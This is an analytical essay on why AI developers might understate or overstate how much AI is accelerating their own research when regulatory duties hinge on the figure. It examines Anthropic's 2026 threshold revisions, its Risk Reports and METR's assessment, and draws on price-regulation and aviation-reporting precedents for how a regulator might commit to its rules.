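Reported waiting times in England improved greatly under these targets, and Bevan and Hood accept that some of the improvement was real. They could not say how much, because nobody had audited the data systematically. A regulator that received acceleration figures without access to the underlying records would have the same problem. Only the first of these methods involved recording a false number. The others changed what was counted and when counting started, and a developer has plenty of room to do both when calculating an acceleration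 figure.

### Six choices behind an acceleration figure

The baseline matters most in principle. The example in Anthropic's current policy uses a baseline of 9-fold effective scaleup a year. An earlier version of the policy put the rate at 35-fold, partly on an informal estimate of gains made after a model's main training, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. A year of 81-fold progress gives an acceleration figure of 2 against the first baseline and

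ln 81 / ln 35 ≈ 1.24

against the second. The 9 was only an illustration and the two numbers may not count the same things, but a developer free to pick between them could move its figure by more than a third.

The choice of years has a similar effect. According to Anthropic's policy page, the February 2026 version of the policy referred to progress from 2018 to 2024. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. In February 2025, eight months before that period ended, Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code, and Claude's share of the company's new code began to climb from the low single digits to more than 80%. If AI was already speeding up research in those eight months, the baseline is too fast and the acceleration measured against it is too low.

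A model can show a small gain on one benchmark and a large gain on another. The August Risk Report covered an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month's progress. On a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it a full range of general skills. The gain on that test also depends on the comparison model, since it is 12.5 points over Mythos 5 but 8 over the older Mythos Preview, which had scored 54.8%.

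A developer could also keep using a benchmark after its models have nearly reached the top score, when even large improvements add few points. Chan and colleagues warn that results depend on how the tester sets up the task and the software around the model, and that companies could leave out weak results. Under an acceleration rule, a developer would instead have a reason to leave out strong results.

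Whether a report counts unreleased models matters more as companies keep more models unreleased. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, so a figure based on released models would not include it. Suppose a developer's released models gain 10 points in a year, the same as in the baseline, while its best internal model gains 20. The acceleration figure is 1 if only released models count and 2 if internal ones do. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to cover any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research, but lets the company judge which other internal models are risky enough to include. Anthropic did include Model 2, and Mowshowitz lists several good reasons why a company might not release such a model, so the case shows the size of the gap between released and internal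 models, but not an attempt to hide it.

Deciding how much progress to credit to AI takes even more judgement. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic believes AI did not cause the jump in capability that put Mythos several months ahead of the trend. METR credited AI with much of Anthropic's recent gain without decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). In an invented example, a developer gains 20 points in a year against a baseline of 10, and 6 of the 20 come from one idea. If the developer credits the idea to its human staff and excludes those points, its figure drops from 2 to 1.4 times the baseline. But the people who had the idea may have used AI to test it, and they may honestly not know whether they would have found it otherwise.

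The coverage date is the day a report describes. Anthropic introduced it in July so that it would not have to update a long report for last-minute changes. The August report used all of the 30 days allowed before publication. It covered the company's models as of 15 July and came out on 14 August, the same day as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If the true figure grows 5% a month, a report published 30 days after its coverage date could give 1.95 when the figure had already reached 2.05. The gap between reports matters more. Anthropic can wait up to six months before publishing again, so just before a new report appears, the latest published information can be seven months old. At the same growth rate, a developer that truthfully reported 1.9 would by then be at about 2.7.

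A developer can also change how a threshold is defined. The February wording of Anthropic's threshold could have meant doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. Had it meant productivity, the March poll in which staff estimated a fourfold gain would already have put the company over the threshold. The July revision excluded cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown.

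Both changes ruled out an interpretation under which Anthropic would have crossed the threshold sooner. Anthropic gave good reasons for each, since productivity and progress are different things. But a company that redefines a threshold as it approaches it makes its record hard to interpret. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to modify a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects a developer to act as if a model had crossed the threshold if the model was plainly dangerous but did not meet the threshold as written.

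In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold in an older version of its policy. It also said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every clearly stronger model, so it did much of the extra work that crossing the threshold would have required, without saying that the model had crossed it.

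A developer could defend each of these choices separately, but their effects compound, so three decisions that each lower the figure by 5% lower it by about 14% together.

The incentive also extends to measures that no rule mentions. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) gives the example of a school that never ties pay to test scores. Its teachers may still teach to the test, because good scores make them look talented and can bring a higher salary later. Likewise, if officials use staff surveys and code statistics to judge how fast a developer is moving, the developer has a reason to manage those numbers even if its duties formally depend on something else.

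### How much time shading buys

Fast growth limits what a developer can gain from all this. Suppose it shades every report by a fraction *s* while its true figure grows by a fraction *g* each month. Its reported figure reaches the threshold late by

−ln(1 − *s*) / ln(1 + *g*) months.

If the true figure grows by 5% a month, shading reports down by 15% delays the reported crossing of a threshold by ln(1/0.85) / ln(1.05) = 0.1625 / 0.0488, or about 3.3 months. The delay is the same whatever the level of the threshold.

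| Monthly growth of the true figure | Delay from shading by 15% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16.3 months |
| 2% | 8.2 months |
| 5% | 3.3 months |
| 10% | 1.7 months |

To keep delaying, the developer has to understate its figure by more each month. It can stay just under 2 by understating the figure by 25% six months after the true value crosses 2, and by 44% after a year. By then it would have to defend a report of 2 against a best estimate of almost 3.6, and many employees would know the report was too low.

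A short delay also saves little money. In an earlier example, a low report permanently avoided a duty costing 5 a year, a saving equivalent to 45 today. If the developer will cross the threshold anyway and can only delay it by 3.3 months, it saves about 1.4. A modest penalty, or a modest benefit from looking fast, would make shading pointless. This is a strong reason to doubt that a developer whose research is speeding up quickly would take serious risks to stay under a threshold.

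The delay can matter more to everyone else than its length suggests, because the developer in this example is progressing at between 2 and 2.35 times the baseline rate while the reported figure catches up. In those 3.3 months it makes over seven months' worth of progress at the baseline rate, all under the lighter rules. If it trains its next model in that time, a safeguard that arrives afterwards can't affect how that model was trained.

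Infrequent reports can lengthen the delay. With a report every six months, there is a 56% chance that one falls between the true crossing and the reported one. If one does, the developer gains a full six months, and otherwise the shading gains it nothing. A developer that can choose its publication date within a window, as Anthropic can, has some control over whether a report falls in that gap.

A delay of a few months also matters if something important happens during it, such as a share sale, a bid for a government contract or a legislative decision about where to set a threshold. If a law assigned each developer to a category for the whole year based on its figure on 1 January, a delay of a few weeks around that date would give a developer twelve months of lighter duties.

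The calculation also assumes that growth continues. If the true figure levelled off at 2.2, a developer that understated it by 15% would report 1.87 every time and never cross the threshold.

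## What AI developers' successive reports show so far

Anthropic's publications from 2026 provide a first, small test of these predictions. Within a few months, the company's estimate of its own speedup came close to 2x. In the same period, it rewrote its threshold, published a Risk Report and gave an outside evaluator access to its data.

### February to July: weak evidence and a narrower threshold

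The earliest evidence is staff opinion. *wunan's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gives figures from a late-2025 system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model. Power users at Anthropic reported a median speedup of 2x in their own work and a mean above 3x. Forum users reacted with disbelief, partly because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

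The February Risk Report dealt mainly with full automation. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that this left out a middle case, in which AI speeds up research substantially before it can take over. METR agreed with the conclusion because newer evidence, including its own tests of the model, supported it, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had also based much of its case on unpublished material, such as internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR recommended reporting other evidence that would give earlier warning than a staff survey.

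Anthropic then changed the threshold twice. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) set it at progress twice as fast as the company would expect without significant AI contributions. Anthropic described the April edits as mostly clarifications, with some substantive changes to match its original intent.

The July wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), makes the threshold harder to meet in two ways. Progress must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained without significant help from AI. And the trend must now seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it could. Anthropic explained that it did not want to count cases where AI merely keeps progress steady, and conceded that the threshold had been difficult to put into practice.

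The extra baseline can change the answer. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Anthropic would expect a 9-fold effective scaleup per year without AI but had once sustained 12-fold. A year of 100-fold progress gives

ln 100 / ln 9 ≈ 2.10

under the April wording, which is over the threshold. Against the faster baseline it gives

ln 100 / ln 12 ≈ 1.85,

which is under it. The July wording took effect a week before 15 July, the date whose models the next Risk Report covered.

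### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August Risk Report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic also said it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

METR also read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR worked out an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In METR's view, readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating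 AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's best estimate was below 2, and it reported a speedup below 2, so this was not understatement by the strict definition, which compares a report with the developer's own best estimate. But the public wording left out how close the call was. If Anthropic thought its central estimate was probably too high, it must have put the chance of having reached 2 at less than half, but readers could not tell whether that meant 5% or 45%. Someone who saw only "not yet" could reasonably have thought the speedup was about 1.4.

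Anthropic and METR may also have made different comparisons. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes Anthropic's claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace. The two comparisons give the same result only if the pace would have stayed the same without AI.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported. This is evidence against a general habit of understating findings, but not against understating them at one particular threshold.

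### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

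The public part of the estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent pace is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and METR's other choices matter at least as much. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks varies, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent acceleration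 look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

A one-time jump can also look like a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and found that this fit the data quite well. On this reading, Anthropic's progress sped up for good, but to less than double the earlier rate. Mowshowitz notes that one could even argue from the public models alone that there was a jump and no lasting change in the rate. METR found a lasting change more plausible in light of the newer unreleased models.

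Most, but not all, of the METR team supported the overall estimate of about 2, and they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and may not extend to messier work that can't be graded automatically.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration but was less sure what had caused it. It called its 80% estimate of AI's share a guess and thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

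Staff also voted in informal Slack polls in October, using emoji. On average they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how such a large number could fit with a mere doubling of progress. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) In Anthropic's illustration, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so they contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps its old pace, efficiency has to supply the whole increase:

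before: 1 + 1 = 2; after: 1 + 3 = 4.

Efficiency must therefore improve three times as fast. If research output depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, tripling output with the same compute takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 because each discovery takes more work than the last.

The match with the poll is weak support, since METR treated the votes as very loose evidence. Even a perfectly accurate poll would not settle whether Anthropic had passed an acceleration of 2. A 12-fold productivity gain would convert to an acceleration of 1.6 using the exponent derived earlier from Anthropic's estimate, and 2.9 using the one from Redwood Research's.

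Anthropic redacted evidence that included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

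METR disclosed two pressures on its judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that hopes to return next year has a milder version of the developer's problem, because what it writes now can change the terms of its later access.

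### The year's figures side by side

Two system cards came out between the August report and METR's assessment. Mowshowitz cites a speedup of at least 1.5 from the Claude Opus 5.5 card, published in late September, and about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model.

| Source | Acceleration figure | Staff estimate of their own speedup |
|---|---|---|
| System card, late 2025 | | 2 (median, power users) |
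| Staff poll, March 2026 | | 4 (median) |
| August Risk Report, public version | below 2 | |
| August Risk Report, private version | just below 2 | |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | at least 1.5 | |
| Haiku system card | about 1.7 | |
| METR, benchmark estimate | 1.9 | |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 | |
| Slack polls, October | | 12 (mean) |

The acceleration figures are not directly comparable. The 1.5 is a lower bound, so the drop after August may not be real. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding newer internal models to the calculation, so it doesn't mean that research sped up by that much in the weeks between. The even steps from 1.5 to 1.9 are not evidence of smoothing, although they resemble the smoothed series in the earlier example.

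In the same week as METR's assessment, Cotra quoted Anthropic's statement in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it. In the amendment to the prospectus that month, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on expected models.

A small rise in the true figure could explain that change of wording, without any change in candour. If the figure was 1.97 in mid-July and grew by half a percent a month, it would have reached 2 by mid-October.

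### What other developers have published

OpenAI and Google have released data on their internal task horizons. A task horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a person would need, that AI completes at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with horizons that Naam infers from benchmarks. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than popular extrapolations predict.

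These horizons do not translate directly into acceleration figures. AI with a one-hour horizon could speed up research considerably if researchers mostly do one-hour tasks, but very little if they mostly wait for week-long experiments.

OpenAI's own policy gives it little reason at this stage to prefer a reassuringly short horizon. The policy's highest threshold is five times the 2024 pace, so a company at twice that pace would have no reason under that rule to understate it. The prospect of a law with a lower threshold could still give it one.

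Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, not the speed of the companies' research. Anthropic appears to be the only developer that has repeatedly made public statements about its acceleration, and the only one with an outside estimate based on internal data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic is accelerating more than other developers or just disclosing more.

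### Explanations that do not need a ratchet

Honest uncertainty explains much of the August wording. People who had no duties depending on their estimates also guessed low. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. After eleven weeks with the data, METR still found anything from 1.3 to 3 unsurprising. With a range that wide, a careful company could have estimated a speedup above or below 2 in July.

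Uncertainty does not explain why Anthropic expressed more doubt in private than in public, because it had the same information when it wrote both versions. The explanation might be ordinary simplification, since a drafter who wants a short answer to whether the company has crossed a threshold may write "not yet" and leave the qualifications for the longer version. If so, simplifying moved the public wording towards the side of the threshold that is less burdensome for the company, as a ratchet effect would.

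Trade secrecy explains the redactions in METR's assessment well, since estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks could show a competitor where to look for improvements. It explains the August wording less well, because a rival would learn little about Anthropic's methods from the admission that its speedup might exceed 2. Under its policy, Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report and aims to justify it briefly. The secrecy explanation would be stronger if Anthropic marked a redaction at the August passage.

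Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted METR's October review of a different part of the August report, the section on misaligned models. By contrast, it made no redactions there, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. One would expect this whether Anthropic mainly protects information that could speed up rivals or is only sensitive about acceleration. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked solely from the internal Risk Report, so they had fewer secrets to give away than the team that spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data.

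Anthropic tightened access inside the company as well. Until July it shared unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some information is both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive, especially as the company grows. That is consistent with fear of leaks. The change also means fewer people could notice if a published figure fell below the company's best estimate.

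The difficulty of defining the threshold could explain the revisions, even if no one wished to avoid crossing it. Both revisions made the threshold harder to meet, but that would happen a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to make it harder or easier. Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in 2026. In April, a model had to give significant help with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. By July, it had to substitute for scarce experts, which is harder to meet, but the weapons only had to be comparably destructive to COVID-19, which is easier.

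Anthropic declared that it had met the acceleration threshold four months after making that threshold stricter, without waiting for a current model to show the full doubling. A company determined to stay below the threshold could have waited for more data. Anthropic also gave METR the private version that made the August wording look too low.

The ratchet interpretation is possible but unproven. The best evidence for it is the gap between the two August versions, along with two revisions that each postponed crossing a threshold. However, Anthropic had already volunteered for the outside review that crossing would bring, so it had little to gain from a few months' delay unless it was thinking of future laws.

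### Reasons to report a high figure

A developer may also want its figure to look high. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. It also reported that, in a test of speeding up training code, the speedup had risen from about 3 times with a May 2025 model to about 52 times with Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* points out that the numbers were unaudited and came days after the company filed to go public.

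Numbers like these can attract investors and recruits, and they can also support a policy argument. Chan and Huamani note that during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive urged the industry to slow down, and such a call is more persuasive when progress is visibly speeding up.

None of this shows that Anthropic inflated anything. Anthropic warned that its eightfold code figure overstated the gain in productivity, which a company that cared only about impressing investors would have had little reason to do.

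Economists say an agent has countervailing incentives when it gains from exaggerating in some situations and from understating in others. In an invented example, each extra point of reported acceleration earns a developer 60 from investors and recruits, but each point above 1.8 also brings duties that cost 100. A report that misses the truth by *d* costs the developer 200*d*², as before, so the marginal penalty is 400*d* per point of error.

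Well below 1.8, the developer overstates until the growing penalty matches the reward:

400*d* = 60, so *d* = 0.15.

Well above 1.8, reporting an extra point loses the developer 100 and earns it 60, a net loss of 40, so the developer understates by 40/400 = 0.10. Every developer with a true figure between 1.65 and 1.9 reports 1.8, because a higher figure would lose more than it earns and a lower one would give up the reward.

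| True figure | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.55 |
| 1.6 | 1.75 |
| 1.8 | 1.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.90 |

If these are four successive reports from one developer, the true figure rises by 0.6 and the reported one by only 0.35. Someone who trusted the reports would think that acceleration was levelling off. These deliberate errors also fall on both sides of the truth, as honest mistakes should over time, which weakens one of the simplest checks for bias. An auditor would have to check whether the reports were too high when the developer was far below the threshold and too low when it was near.

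Investors and regulators both read a public figure, which also complicates the developer's incentives. Suppose each reported point gains the developer 60 from investors and loses it 60 through a regulator's duties. If the developer could report to each audience privately, it would give investors a figure 0.15 too high and the regulator one 0.15 too low. In a single public report the two incentives cancel, and the developer does best by reporting the true figure. The incentives will rarely cancel exactly, and the balance can shift, for instance when a share sale makes investors' opinions unusually valuable for a few months.

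Vague wording weakens this discipline. If a developer reports a speedup of 1.97 times, investors and regulators have to deal with the same number. If it writes that research is significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, investors can focus on the first half of the sentence and regulators on the second. Anthropic's August wording had this form, whether or not anyone chose it for that reason.

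Anthropic's statement to investors in November suggested faster progress than its public statement in August. The difference is weak evidence that it told the two audiences different things, because three months had passed and the later statement covered expected models. A company selling shares also has to disclose material risks, so its lawyers may insist on mentioning a threshold that the company could soon cross. Here, that duty pushed the company towards reporting faster progress, even if it had no wish to boast.

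### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Anthropic has to publish its next Risk Report by mid-February 2027. Because it has already declared the threshold met, its own policy no longer gives it a reason to keep the figure below 2. It could use the extra data to re-estimate how fast it was moving in July 2026. A new estimate close to 1.97 would support the view that the August figure was honest. An estimate of 2.5 would need an explanation, which might be that the data had improved.

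A sudden rise in the reported figure would be more informative if outside measures did not rise with it. If Anthropic's next report gives 2.6 while METR's benchmark estimate rises only from 1.9 to 2.0, either something the benchmarks miss has improved very quickly or the earlier reports were too low.

A reviewer with full access could sort the redacted passages by how useful they would be to a rival and by whether they point to faster or slower progress. If Anthropic redacts technical details regardless of direction, secrecy is the better explanation. If it redacts evidence of faster progress but publishes equally technical evidence of delays, that would support the ratchet explanation. The reviewer could publish the number of passages in each category without revealing their contents.

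Future revisions of the threshold offer a slower test. If the only difficulty is defining the threshold, some revisions should eventually make it easier to cross. Any pressure to report high figures should be strongest around the share sale. If that pressure affected Anthropic's reports, the company's most flattering metrics should become less prominent after the sale, or their caveats should get longer.

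The most useful comparison would be with a developer that has a different threshold. METR could apply its method at OpenAI, where a true figure near 2 would still be far below the highest threshold. If both companies' published figures were lower than METR's estimates by about the same amount, the cause would more likely be the difficulty of measurement or a shared caution about publishing. A shortfall only at Anthropic would suggest that its threshold had influenced its reporting, provided that both companies had equal control over what METR could see and publish.

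## Ways a regulator can bind itself

A regulator writing a new rule could try to remove developers' motive to understate automation in their reports. It would have to limit what it may later do with the figures, and developers would have to believe it would keep to those limits. Price regulators have made promises of this kind since the 1980s, and at least one of those promises was broken under public pressure.

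### Duties fixed for several years

When the British government privatised BT, its telephone monopoly, it wanted to hold prices down without taking away all the company's gains from efficiency. *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* (Littlechild, 2024) describes the formula Littlechild proposed in 1983, RPI − X. A company's prices may rise each year by the rate of inflation, measured by the Retail Price Index, minus a fixed number X. With inflation at 5% and X at 3%, prices may rise by 2%. If the company cuts costs faster than the formula requires, it keeps the extra profit until the regulator sets a new X, usually after five years.

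A law could likewise fix a developer's testing and security duties for five years, whatever the developer reported during that time. In the British system, the regulator's commitment was credible partly because a company that rejected the new terms could take the dispute to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, a separate public body.

Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, still uses this method, setting the revenue of 16 regional companies every five years, according to the *PR24 Final determinations summary*. The National Audit Office (2002) found that customers of companies under RPI − X had received lower prices and better service. Littlechild cites an estimate that the electricity distributors' operating costs fell by about 20% in real terms between 1994/95 and 1997/98. The distributors had also been privatised a few years earlier, so the fall can't all be attributed to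 the price cap.

### When companies cut their costs

If a regulator fixes its terms for a set period, the ratchet effect can still arise when those terms are reset. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Efficiency Benefit Sharing Scheme for Electricity Network Service Providers* (2013) explains why. The regulator typically forecasts a company's costs for the next five years from its actual costs in the fourth year of the current five-year period. The company therefore has a reason to spend more in that base year and to delay lasting savings until afterward.

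The table shows how much of a permanent saving the company would keep under such a rule, at a discount rate of 6%.

| Year in which the saving begins | Years the company keeps it | Share of its total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 21% |
| 3 | 3 | 16% |
| 4 (base year) | 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 6 | 30% |

A manager who finds a saving in year 4 can nearly triple its value to the company by waiting a year.

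Australia's rolling scheme lets the company keep each gain for six years, including the year it occurs, regardless of when in the regulatory period that is. This removes the reason to delay improvements. In the regulator's worked example, a company improves by 7 in year 3. It keeps the 7 for the last three years of the period, and the regulator then adds 7 to its allowed revenue for the first three years of the next. Losses carry over in the same way, so the company cannot profit by inflating its costs in the base year. The Australian Energy Regulator puts the company's share of any gain at about 30%, which matches the last row of the table. Most of the ratchet remains because customers get the other 70%.

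German electricity networks provide evidence of the base-year problem. The Bundesnetzagentur's *The main tools of incentive regulation in Germany* describes how officials set each operator's base level from a single year's accounts and keep it for the whole period. Hellwig (2020), in *Low-Powered vs High-Powered Incentives*, found that relatively efficient operators ran up more costs in the base year when they were under a weaker incentive scheme, as one would expect if efficient companies were trying to pass as inefficient ones.

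There is less evidence that rolling schemes help. According to *Fine-tuning RPI* (2005), a study of English and Welsh water companies by the consultancy Oxera, productivity grew by 2.2% a year early in one control period and by 1.3% later. Ofwat announced a rolling scheme in March 1999, partway through the next period, and growth then rose from 2.4% to 5.0%. But Ofwat had also set a tougher cost target, and Oxera had no comparison group. The increase also came entirely from weaker companies catching up, while progress among the best ones slowed.

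In its *Review of incentive schemes for networks* (2023), the Australian Energy Regulator decided to keep its schemes, with modifications, on the grounds that most of the benefits had gone to consumers.

Reports differ from cost savings in one important way. A saving lasts, but a developer writes each report afresh, so it needs to distort only the one that counts. Suppose a law sets duties for years 6 to 10 from the report in year 4, with the same invented numbers as before: each reported point costs 100 a year, the interest rate is 10%, and a report that misses the truth by *d* costs 200*d*². One more point in year 4 then costs the developer about 345 in today's money, so it understates by

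345 / 400 ≈ 0.86.

A developer at 1.9 would report 1.04 in its fourth report. Its other four reports would not affect its duties, so they could be truthful, and they would make the fourth look obviously too low. But if the regulator used them to correct the fourth, they would affect the developer's duties, and it would understate them too. If the regulator averaged all five reports instead, the developer would understate each by between 0.13 and 0.19.

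Under a rolling scheme, a regulator might wait a fixed interval, say 18 months, after a developer reports a higher figure before imposing the heavier duties that figure triggers. Developers would no longer gain by holding back a high figure until just after a reset. They would still have a reason to understate their figures, because the heavier duties would eventually apply.

Fixed periods also make work uneven. Infrastructure UK's *Smoothing investment cycles in the water sector* cites British Water's estimate that the five-year cycle lowers productivity by 3 to 5% through redundancy and rehiring costs alone. British Water represents the industry's suppliers, which have an interest in steadier orders, but a developer could easily create a similar cycle by hiring security staff before each review and cutting back after it.

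### How an agreed price control came apart

In August 1994 Littlechild, by then the electricity regulator, proposed new five-year controls for the 12 distributors in England and Wales. Prices would fall by 11 to 17% at once, and X would be 2 after that. All the companies accepted.

Then one of the companies, Northern Electric, tried to fend off a takeover by offering its shareholders large payments. A newspaper put the total at £530 million, for a business the government had sold five years earlier for £300 million. Several papers called for the regulator's resignation. The minister responsible for the industry told the regulator that the decision was his, but that the minister would have to consider acting if the regulator did not.

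The law required the regulator to consider any comments on the final wording of the controls. Nobody had objected, so he asked a representative of large energy users whether the group had thought of submitting the rise in share prices as new information. The group did so, and on 7 March 1995 he cited the submission as his reason for reopening the review. "Sometimes one needs a fig leaf," he writes. The distributors' shares fell by 20%.

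The new review found nothing in the companies' costs that justified a tighter control. The official leading it worked backwards from a reduction that the public might accept. A ruling in another company's appeal then provided a technical argument worth about £1 billion. The regulator cut prices by a further 10 to 13% in the second year and raised X to 3, and every company accepted these changes too.

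The regulator did not keep the promise, despite the formula, the appeal body and his own wish to protect the system he had invented, and even though nobody's safety was at risk. But the 20% fall in operating costs came mostly after the reopening, so companies evidently still found it worth becoming more efficient. A promise may keep much of its effect after one exception, especially if companies expected some exceptions all along. Littlechild now thinks he should probably have intervened earlier, and he recommends adjusting faster to changing conditions.

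### A schedule that ignores the developer's own reports

A regulator could also publish a timetable that requires every large developer to have outside review from one date and stronger security from another. The training-compute thresholds in European and Californian law already work roughly like this, as would the waiting period that Amodei proposes after each new model. Developers' reports wouldn't change their duties, so no developer would gain by distorting its report. Anyone could also easily check the regulator's actions against the published timetable.

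The weakness of a uniform price cap is that companies differ. In 1986 Littlechild suggested a single price-cap figure, X, for ten regional water authorities, partly to avoid negotiating ten separate ones. The government decided that the authorities' costs and investment needs were too different and gave each its own figure, allowing price rises of 3 to 7 percentage points above inflation for the first five years. Littlechild accepts that he underestimated the difficulties of a uniform figure.

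A regulator that commits to a flat schedule may still do no worse than one that reads the reports. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 developers were fast, half of the fast ones lied, and the regulator's resulting mistakes caused a loss of 60. If it had ignored the reports and imposed heavy duties on everyone, it would have wrongly burdened 60 slow developers, which is also a loss of 60. But the slow developers would be worse off, because the duties would cost each of them 100 instead of an expected 60.

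"Yardstick" regulation sets a company's terms from other companies' results. In the extreme case, according to *Revenue Cap vs. Yardstick Competition*, a study of German networks, the regulated firm cannot influence the cost base at all. If three developers shared an obligation base that followed the average of their reports, each report would move the base only a third as much as before, and the understatement in the planning formula would fall from 0.21 to 0.07. If each developer's base excluded its own report, the developer would gain nothing by understating but could burden its rivals by exaggerating. Because there are so few developers, they might also agree to report low figures together.

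### A wall between collecting reports and enforcing rules

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports.

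Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes the details that identify a pilot before it adds a report to its database, and returns the slip with the pilot's name. Federal rules prohibit the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it another way. The FAA's promise not to use the reports is credible because NASA holds them and soon no longer has the names. The system has received more than two million reports.

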